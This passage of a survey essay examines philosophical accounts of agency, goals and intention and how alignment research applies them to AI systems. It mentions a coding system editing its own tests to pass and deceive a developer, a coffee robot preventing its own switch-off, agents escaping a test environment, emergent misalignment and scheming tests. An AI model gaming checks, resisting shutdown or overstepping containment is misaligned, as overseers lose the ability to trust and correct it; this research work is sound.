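where *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* discounts later rewards, and *a*′ is the best action in the new situation *s*′. Suppose a jump earns nothing but lands the character where the best next action is worth 10. If *γ* is 0.9 and the current estimate for the jump is 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and the system raises its estimate. Over many attempts, credit for the final reward passes back to the jumps that made it possible. Butlin concludes that such systems perform actions and have goals, while AlexNet's parts have only functions.

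On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. A second network trained on labelled examples to copy every move of a reinforcement learning agent would behave identically but would not be an agent. Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. Many language models now also learn from reward over long tasks, which brings them much closer to meeting his conditions.

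A LessWrong post, *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, questions whether the usual term "agent" is evidence of anything. AI researchers were already calling these systems agents by 1995, before deep learning, so they can't have chosen the word after studying what deep networks learn. Butlin argues for using the word, but his argument doesn't establish how the network makes its choices, which is the post's concern.

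The word "goal" causes similar trouble. For Butlin, a goal is a standard that comes from learning to get more reward. Another alignment post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to do something other than maximize its reward signal. Both claims can be true, because Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind.

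### Goals that come from people

Some philosophers trace a machine's goals to people instead of to its training. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa discusses a program that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. Its designers chose the aim of getting people to seek help, and any goal the program sets itself is a sub-goal of theirs. Tracing goals to designers is a sensible way to decide who is responsible when the program fails, but it is less helpful for describing the CoinRun agent, because running past the coin serves none of its designers' goals.

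*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) applies a similar idea to the parts of a network. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is the chatbot's function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. A component's function is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer those questions, even if nobody knows about the component. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because its minerals form crack-resistant plates, and the paper argues that this was the minerals' function although no Roman knew about it. A network's functions can therefore change while the network stays the same. The CoinRun agent is defective as a coin collector, but it would work perfectly for someone who wanted a character that runs to the end.

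According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a language model's values come mostly from the people who wrote its training texts, who neither designed nor used the model and had very diverse goals. The paper uses this to argue against the idea that a future AI will be a single-minded optimizer. This diversity is a good reason not to expect a language model to start with one simple goal, but later training by reward could still favour some of these goals over others.

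### Does a goal require search?

The parallel between mesa-optimization and the theories of function is limited because only mesa-optimization requires search. A heart has a function, and a frog's visual state can represent something, without either comparing plans. The CoinRun agent may also have only a habit of moving right and jumping over things. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether search is enough.

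A system could also search without a history. Suppose a network's numbers formed, by chance, a program that searches for routes to coins. It would be an optimizer, but it would have no proper function on Millikan's theory and no goal on Butlin's. Philosophers discuss a human version called swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by accident in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not at first be an agent.

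Alignment researchers have more reason to resist that conclusion, since an accidental optimizer could do as much damage as a trained one. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a LessWrong conversation between Ramana, Steve and John, Steve presents the philosophical theories and Ramana calls evolution a "red herring". A heart that formed in a swamp would still pump, and Ramana asks what about the heart as it is now gives it a function. John suggests that something has a purpose when the shortest description of it is as the solution to an optimization problem. For example, describing a network as the result of training to play Go takes less space than listing all its parameters. Steve likes the idea but points out that a rock is also easier to describe if one knows how it formed.

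By 2025 there was direct evidence that networks can learn to plan. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed it to plan, but they found internal states that represented the routes it was going to push boxes along, and they could change its behaviour by altering those states. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different word. The Sokoban agent comes closer to being a mesa-optimizer, because it seems to evaluate routes and revise them, but the objective by which a network judges its plans is still harder to find than the plans themselves.

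Language models provide more recent evidence than CoinRun about how training generalizes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security class. Training reinforced the same kind of code in both cases, so what the model learned depended on more than the reinforced outputs.

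Stating an agent's goal in words removes some ambiguity, as it would have in CoinRun, but the model that interprets the words was also trained, and it may have learned something its developers didn't intend. This weakens a hopeful argument by two philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they argue that agents built on language models help with goal misgeneralization because they form plans from beliefs and desires that people can understand.

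Philosophers could help alignment researchers clarify what "represented" means in the definition of an optimizer. If engineers find a state in the Sokoban agent that rises and falls with the quality of its plans, they still need to know what would make that state the agent's objective rather than something merely correlated with it. Alignment researchers, in turn, could help philosophers find out which features of a learning history determine what a learner later responds to. Millikan and Neander have had to argue from the evolutionary history of frogs, which nobody can rerun with flies and specks separated.

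## Defining and measuring agency, 2018–2026

To find out whether a network has a goal, engineers need an account of what it means to have one. In a 2019 exchange on the Alignment Forum, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, listed philosophical problems in alignment. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, agreed that philosophers could contribute but wanted almost entirely different things from them. The first item on his list was how to think about agency and goal-directed behaviour, along the lines of Dennett's intentional stance.

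Dai doubted that this left philosophers much to do. He asked whether Dennett was claiming anything more than that treating a thing as a rational agent sometimes helps to predict it, which seemed rather trivial to him. Ngo answered that Dennett was right to ask when the stance is useful, rather than which things are objectively agents, but that the details were still very vague. He didn't think definitions in terms of utility functions helped to fill in those details. This puzzled Dai, who found such definitions appealing in theory and pointed to economics as proof that they work in practice.

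Dai and Ngo may have disagreed less than it seemed. Dai guessed that Ngo had in mind a computation that is *trying* to achieve something in the world, with "trying" spelled out in much more detail, and was sympathetic to that idea. Ngo's complaint also had some basis because, as Shah had pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function, so having one doesn't distinguish a system that is trying from one that isn't. Economists can mostly ignore this problem because they start with people and firms, which everyone already treats as agents.

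### What the forums took from Dennett

Two years later, jbkjr (2021), a research fellow whom Ngo mentored, returned to Dennett's book and summarized it for forum readers in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. The post advises alignment researchers to ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what they know about it, instead of asking whether the systems they build will "be agents". It retells Dennett's story of superintelligent Martians, to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to us. The Martians can predict human society from physics without needing to ascribe beliefs to anyone. jbkjr concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only a fact about how well the intentional stance works for a particular observer.

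Dennett himself called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that an observer can discern only by adopting the stance, and he thought the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour. jbkjr's post reports this too. But Alex Flint, who like jbkjr admired Dennett, reviewed the post a year or so later and took the "real point" to be that there is no fact of the matter about whether anything, including a person, really is an agent. This small mistranslation would lead anyone who knew Dennett only from the review to take him for a sceptic about agency, although he had described his position as a mild realism.

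Shah raised a more serious difficulty in the comments on jbkjr's post. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous has to predict that a system will do something new after deployment, and the usual reason given is that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. If having a goal just means that the intentional stance reliably predicts what the system does, then the evidence for that reliability comes only from situations where humanity survived. That evidence gives no clear reason to expect the stance to stay reliable in a situation where it predicts human extinction. The CoinRun agent lends this worry some support, because "it wants the coin" predicted the agent's behaviour throughout training but failed once the coin moved.

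jbkjr replied that one can demand more of an ascription, namely that it also hold in new situations. To know which ascriptions will, one needs assumptions about how the system works inside, but these add to Dennett's concept without replacing it. Shah agreed with all of this. So the two of them accepted Dennett's account of what people mean by "agent", and also accepted that the case for danger needs evidence from somewhere else.

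Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that even the meaning was incomplete. If someone moves a metal ball around with a hidden magnet, the ball may look as if it is pursuing something, but most people would stop calling it an agent once they learned about the magnet. A defender of Dennett can say that the ball and the person with the magnet are together the agent. That seems right, but the observer can only discover this by looking beyond the ball's movements.

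### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation maps inputs to outputs, while an agent explanation derives the outputs from a goal the system is trying to achieve.

Their test case is a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis is a table of reactions that fixes the next move, apart from occasional deviations, by the triangle's last move and what is now in front of it. An agent hypothesis picks a balloon and predicts that the triangle will mostly take the quickest way there. Orseau and colleagues average over the hypotheses of each kind, treat the two kinds as equally likely at the start, and apply Bayes' rule:

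P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities on the right, so a lower score means a less surprising path.

| Path | Score as device | Score as agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
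| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by a little |

The scores for the straight path differ by 6.85, so the path is about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable under the agent explanation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 99.9%.

Someone watching the triangle in the second row might well say that it wants to avoid walls, but the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path without mentioning a want.

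Another triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned away to a different one. If the list of possible agents includes only those that keep a single goal, the device explanation scores better, with 64.49 against 92.14 for the agent explanation (lower is better). If the list also includes agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation scores 30.30 and is clearly better. The triangle's movement is the same in both calculations, so the result changes only because the observer's idea of an agent does. A triangle heading deliberately for an empty corner would also score badly as an agent, because none of the four possible goals is a corner.

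Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal observer, a counterpart to Dennett's Martians, who can use any program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. A device program can contain an interpreter that runs descriptions of agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter, however long the observer watches. The agent explanation can keep a larger advantage only if the observer also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. The intentional stance is therefore useful because observers have limited time, which was Dennett's reason for using it on a chess computer.

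### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying systems as agents or devices. They measure how much a possible goal, written as a utility function *U*, helps to predict what a system does. To derive predictions from *U*, they model something that pursues it with a given level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps the prediction from assuming anything beyond the goal and the skill, and gives the method its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

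For one choice among *n* actions, with β for skill, the predicted probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

*p*_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(β*U*(*s*, *b*)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The measure compares the best such prediction with a blind guess:

MEG = max_β E[ln *p*_β(*a* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*)

Suppose there is cheese to the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction is the one that also gives 80%, which requires β = ln 2. Then

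MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept the high score for running away because consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success, though they mention that the score could be made negative.

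In effect, the measure applies Dai's tool, the utility function, to Ngo's question. The utility function is now a hypothesis about behaviour instead of the definition of an agent, and the score is how much better the hypothesis predicts that behaviour than guessing does.

Shah's twitching robot could still get the maximum score if the observer let *U* depend on the twitches themselves. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict *U* to other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For a language model, measuring goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. The observer therefore has to decide which effects of the text to measure, and may miss a goal that concerns anything else.

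The score measures how much evidence there is that a system is pursuing a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff, and MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. The agent behaved optimally each time, but its score for reaching the target fell because a larger target is easier to reach by chance. When they instead calculated the score for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behavior, it stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behavior fitted a narrower goal better than the one it had been given.

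MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for the second as for the first. In Anscombe's example, a man pumping poisoned water into a house can harm the people inside only through the water, so he would score at least as high for supplying the water as for poisoning them. Anscombe could tell the means from the end by asking him why he was pumping, but the score can't distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this by calling such means "pseudo-terminal goals".

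They also concede Shah's point, since the measure describes behaviour only in the situations measured. *Discovering Agents* goes beyond those situations by testing whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so by this test the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Most systems trained by reinforcement would likewise change their behaviour only after retraining, so *Discovering Agents* counts the training process as an agent. Butlin also looked at a system's history, but he used it to show that the trained system itself has goals.

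### Is there anything there to measure?

Some philosophers think such measures can't measure goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure it objectively, whether from behaviour or from the inside of a network.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples modify the mouse's grid. In one there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In another a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. They say that the definition then fails to distinguish pursuing a goal from behaving randomly. The problem seems less serious than they suggest. If both moves are worth the same, the formula gives each a probability of one half whatever the value of β, so every mouse scores zero, which is sensible when the mouse's moves make no difference.

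Their objection about precision is harder to answer. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, it might want to eat the cheese now or have it for later, and it might or might not settle for cream cheese. These are slightly different goals, and an experimenter can't tell them apart in a grid with only one piece of cheese. The experimenter can separate any two by building a situation in which they lead to different moves, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but there are endlessly many pairs to separate.

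They also add a second mouse. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to do. Methods exist for such cases, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of choices. This practical obstacle matters because companies increasingly run AI agents in groups.

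Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside a system to find its goals. They say that two systems might pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms, and that a mouse may be searching for cheese while its brain represents only something yellow. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained separate classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because on Butlin's account a network that only sorts examples doesn't have any, and researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity while it works, as Bush's team did with the Sokoban agent. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that a different classifier might have succeeded.

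They associate the internal approach with the "belief desire intention" framework in the philosophy of action, and cite Davidson's 1963 paper for it. The idea they describe, that an inner state is a reason when it causes the action, is Davidson's, but the framework with that name came from Bratman's rival theory.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept that, since they say their measure concerns the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. Two people who agree on the variables and the possible goals will calculate the same number, which is objective enough for many purposes. But the choice of variables depends on what the observer is worried about.

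Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put groups of AI agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. This is a sensible way to catch harmful behaviour that somebody has thought to simulate. But it doesn't avoid Shah's question, because the real world will contain situations that the simulation left out, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the ways people use AI agents keep changing.

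### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to combine both approaches. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, received text maps of grids and had to move to a marked square one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like.

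The model made more mistakes in bigger and more crowded grids, as one would expect of a system that tries and sometimes fails. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time.

Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a key on one of them. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned from its training texts that keys mean progress in games. An observer could describe this behaviour as a second, weaker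 goal of collecting keys or as a habit that the instruction didn't fully suppress, since the movements alone fit both descriptions.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to read from the model's internal activity how it represented each square of the grid. The better probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at finding walls. The model's representation of the grid matters because, if it is wrong, a move that is foolish in the real grid may still be reasonable given that representation.

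Arghal and colleagues found that, averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on that map. They infer that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figures don't quite establish that, though it is plausible. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% versus 82.5%), which is odd if the model was acting on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the fit rose above that for the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal. A wrong map will also make some mistakes look reasonable by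 luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal.

The probes also found traces of plans. Before the model had written out any reasoning, a probe could predict its first five moves exactly from its internal activity in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was much easier to decode, but the map of the grid was harder to decode.

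Davidson's account explains an action by a belief and a desire. Arghal and colleagues recovered something like the belief from the model and took the desire from the instructions they had given it. They then showed that the two together would justify most of what the model did. It is less clear whether the state they decoded *causes* the model's moves. At the points they tested, changing the activity of one layer at a time had no effect, and the model's choices shifted only when they changed every layer at once. Even a clear causal effect would not solve the problem in Davidson's climber example, where a belief and a desire cause a movement that is not an intentional action.

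### Agents with profiles

Most recent definitions don't draw a single line between agents and everything else. *Active Inference* (2026) observes that AI researchers had inherited a "weak" definition from the 1990s, on which an agent is software that runs independently, communicates, reacts to its surroundings and takes the initiative. A "strong" definition that added beliefs, intentions and emotions had less influence. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics associated with more of it: working out independently how to reach a goal, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if designed for a measurable objective, and planning over long periods.

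Three later accounts take a similar approach for different purposes. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) draws on existing philosophical theories to describe a system's "agency profile". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel 2025) is meant to help governments and companies match safeguards to systems. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton try to explain why agency and intelligence develop together, in animals as well as machines.

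| | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness |
| Independence | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | Direct impact | Efficacy | Not listed separately |
| Planning | Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Choosing | Acting for reasons | No human-like mental states required | Representation, expectation, decision-making |
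| Learning from results | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Learning |
| Range of tasks | Not listed separately | Generality | Not listed separately |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each of their dimensions. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from a system that can only do what its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. The efficacy grade depends on both what a system can do and where it operates. For example, a system with few powers over physical objects gets 3 out of 5, the same grade as a more powerful system that can affect the world only through people.

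This makes sense for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but it differs somewhat from how philosophers use the word. On this scale, a model becomes less of an agent when it loses internet access. Few philosophers would say the same of a woman locked in a room, because she can still act intentionally on the options she has left. Grades for efficacy can also change without warning. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have scored lower while their test environment still contained them.

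Chai and Railton go further and call their seven capacities a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time by working together. An agent represents its surroundings, predicts the results of its possible actions, chooses an action, and notices when the result differs from what it expected. Each action also tests its expectations, which it can then correct. This would explain why AI developers who want more intelligent systems keep building systems that act.

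Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that simple systems can be agents, as long as one remembers how few of the capacities they have. A sponge larva has no proper nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is dust. A speck of dust blown about the room might trace the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but it wouldn't be an agent, because nothing organizes its movements around a task.

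*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another way of grading systems, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that could conflict with corrigibility. They based their definition of intentionality on American case law and philosophical writing on intent. One part of the test rates how stable a system's goals are. A system near the bottom of the scale can state its goal but is easy to redirect, while one at the top sustains self-directed agency across contexts. The test measures resistance to *adversarial* redirection specifically. A corrigible system should resist attackers but give way to its overseers, as Soares and colleagues wanted, so a tester who didn't distinguish the two would lower its score for accepting correction.

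### Which disagreements are about words

A panel at a symposium held by IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, asked how to compare philosophical and technical criteria "without referring to different things under the same concept" (IVADO 2026). Yudkowsky's advice to continue the discussion without using the disputed word helps with some of these disagreements.

Distinguishing between broad and narrow uses of "agent" resolves most arguments about simple systems. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier wants AI researchers to reserve the word for systems that things can be "up to", which is closer to philosophers' usage. Chai and Railton are willing to use it for a sponge larva. They could still agree with van Lier about everything that larvae and language models do. Van Lier's proposal has some merit because a narrower meaning is harder to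 misread, but engineers have used the broad one for decades and are unlikely to stop.

The use of "autonomy" also varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes it from agency, so a system that has more tools but stops to ask for approval can have more agency and less autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only part of agency that varies in its experiments. Both papers explain their usage, so a careful reader won't be misled. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also defines "intention" as an impetus for action, so that the term covers both people and machines. Under that definition, even Davidson's climber intended to let go, so it would be a mistake to apply findings about "intention" in this sense to an argument about blame.

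Some disagreements are partly about words and partly about facts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". If this means that people choose what the systems work on, Chai and Railton largely agree, but they don't think an agent has to choose its own ends. If it means that the systems pursue only what somebody programmed, it is a factual claim and looks false, since nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to ignore coins.

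The dispute over acting for reasons is the hardest to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require anything like human beliefs, and give the example of a robot that finds its way around a room without them. Dung makes acting for reasons part of the profile. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) mentions a third position, that a machine can act for reasons even if the usual talk of beliefs and desires doesn't apply to it. Two people might agree on everything a system does and how it works inside, and still disagree about whether it acted for a reason. Dennett would say they have nothing left to disagree about. But Dung suggests that agency may bear on a system's moral status, in which case their disagreement would be about more than words.

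Whether Chai and Railton's capacities go together is a factual question. Shah's question is also factual, and no definition will answer it. Researchers could train several systems to score equally well on the same goal, put them in new situations where that goal and similar goals call for different actions, and see which systems still pursue the original goal. They could then check whether they could have predicted the result from the systems' internals.

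## Intention in research on AI deception, 2018–2026

When alignment researchers began to test language models for lying, manipulation and scheming, they adopted terms that imply intention. On the traditional definition, a liar intends to deceive, so someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is only mistaken. A scheme likewise requires someone who planned it. Engineers can count how often a coding system edits its tests without deciding what it intended, but that count isn't enough evidence to call the system's report a lie.

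Some researchers tried to use words like "lying" and "manipulative" without claiming that AI systems have intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mention a team that defined lying without reference to intent because "intention is not clearly defined for LLMs". Another team described a manipulative system as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", a phrase Ward and colleagues find unclear. The belief-desire-intention programs were little help, because their designers usually took intention as a basic, undefined notion and their framework doesn't combine easily with statistical learning.

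### The counterfactual test

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) aims to help AI systems judge who is responsible for what. It represents a situation with a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others, along with the agent's probabilities and utility function. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome.

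Ward and colleagues build on this. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause *o* by doing *a* if some alternative *a*′ would be at least as good for it, provided that *o* were certain to happen anyway:

E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *a*′, with *o* fixed]

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't burn down the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

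The test can distinguish two versions of the coding system that edits its tests. Suppose both versions aim only to get the code accepted, which has a value of 10, and the effort of editing the tests subtracts 1. One believes that an automatic check accepts any code that passes. The other believes that the developer decides, and that she accepts code when the test results convince her that it works. Editing is worth 9 to both. The table gives the value of leaving the tests alone.

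| What would happen anyway | Automatic check decides | Developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0 | 0 |
| The tests pass | 10 | 10 |
| The developer believes the code works | 0 | 10 |

Both versions intend the tests to pass, since they would have no reason to edit them otherwise. Only the version that expects the developer to decide intends her to hold a false belief. The two have the same utility function and take the same action, so they differ in how they think the edit will work.

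The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he values their deaths equally. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so he intends neither death according to the simple test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway. Here the set contains both deaths, but it would contain only Rufus's if Louis wanted only Rufus dead.

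Ward and colleagues keep this idea but reject another part of the earlier definition, on which the intended outcome is the best one the agent thinks possible. They imagine a video-recommendation algorithm that values only watch time. Its best possible outcome is that a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't cause this. On the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only in that case. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference.

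Under both definitions, the answer depends on how the model is set up. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intended the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one event, he intended the death. They suggest using a single event for someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. By the same reasoning, a model of the coding system that merged "the tests pass" with "the developer believes the code works" would make every such edit an intended deception.

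### What Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman would miss

Anscombe's man at the pump passes the test, as she would want. He would stop pumping if poisoned water were certain to reach the house without him, so by the test he intends to supply it. He intends the poisoning for the same reason. But Anscombe also required him to know what he was doing without observing himself, and the formal definitions drop that condition. Zhang and Varshney keep it in *Conceptualizing Agency*. They argue that people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings, so an AI system's explanations only simulate the practice. Ward and colleagues don't need the system's explanations, which is an advantage if those explanations are unreliable.

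Davidson's example of Larry is a harder case for the formal definitions. Suppose the haircut is worth 5 to him, the cream soda 3, and the walk to Gus −1, so that going is worth 7. Staying at home would be worth 5 if he were certain to get the haircut anyway, 3 if he were certain to get the soda, and 8 if he were certain to get both. Staying is better than going only when both are certain, so by the formal definitions Larry intends to get both. But in Davidson's story he wanted both and went only for the haircut, so his desire for the soda was idle. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no idle desires, because everything it values counts towards every choice. People seem to have them, and trained networks might too.

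Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's climber. Their definition of intention requires an alternative, and they hold that the climber had none when his hands loosened, so he didn't let go intentionally. This is right, but whoever builds the model has to know already that his hands were out of his control, which is what philosophers were trying to explain.

In a related case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Both papers point out that the man didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, which is enough to show that he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. But if he had recognized his uncle just before his nerves made him swerve, whoever builds the model would again have to decide beforehand that swerving wasn't a choice.

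The definitions are closest to Bratman's account of means and ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip any of these steps that were certain to happen anyway. Alignment researchers would call these steps instrumental goals. Ward and colleagues prove that their notion of intention and an existing formal account of instrumental goals both require that the decision can affect the outcome and that the outcome can affect the agent's utility. This is one of the few mathematical proofs relating a term from philosophy to one from alignment.

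Ward and colleagues' definition of intention fits Bratman's idea of commitment less well. They say they capture commitment by defining intention for a whole policy, a rule that settles in advance what the agent does in every situation. Bratman's agents need commitment because they haven't settled everything in advance and must decide whether new information is worth another round of deliberation, a decision that an agent with a complete policy never faces.

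### Testing a trained system

Researchers can't look up a network's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the original definition for a system that always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

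By this test, the CoinRun agent did not run to the end of the level solely to get the coin, because it still ran there when the coin was elsewhere. An agent trained with more varied coin positions did intend to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana" once, it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" but not when the user said "apple", which fits the intention it was told to have. In another case, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user mentioned the explosive, or the mention may have made avoiding harm outweigh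 being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than make an outcome certain. This is a general difficulty with chatbots because the experimenter often has to state the outcome, and the statement can have other effects.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of an autonomous system's agency and intention, for deciding who is responsible after the system causes harm that nobody wanted.

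### Chimpanzees and scheming

While some researchers were defining intention, others were already reporting that language models schemed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) thought the evidence was too weak for strong claims either way. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs tests for scheming itself, and they said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

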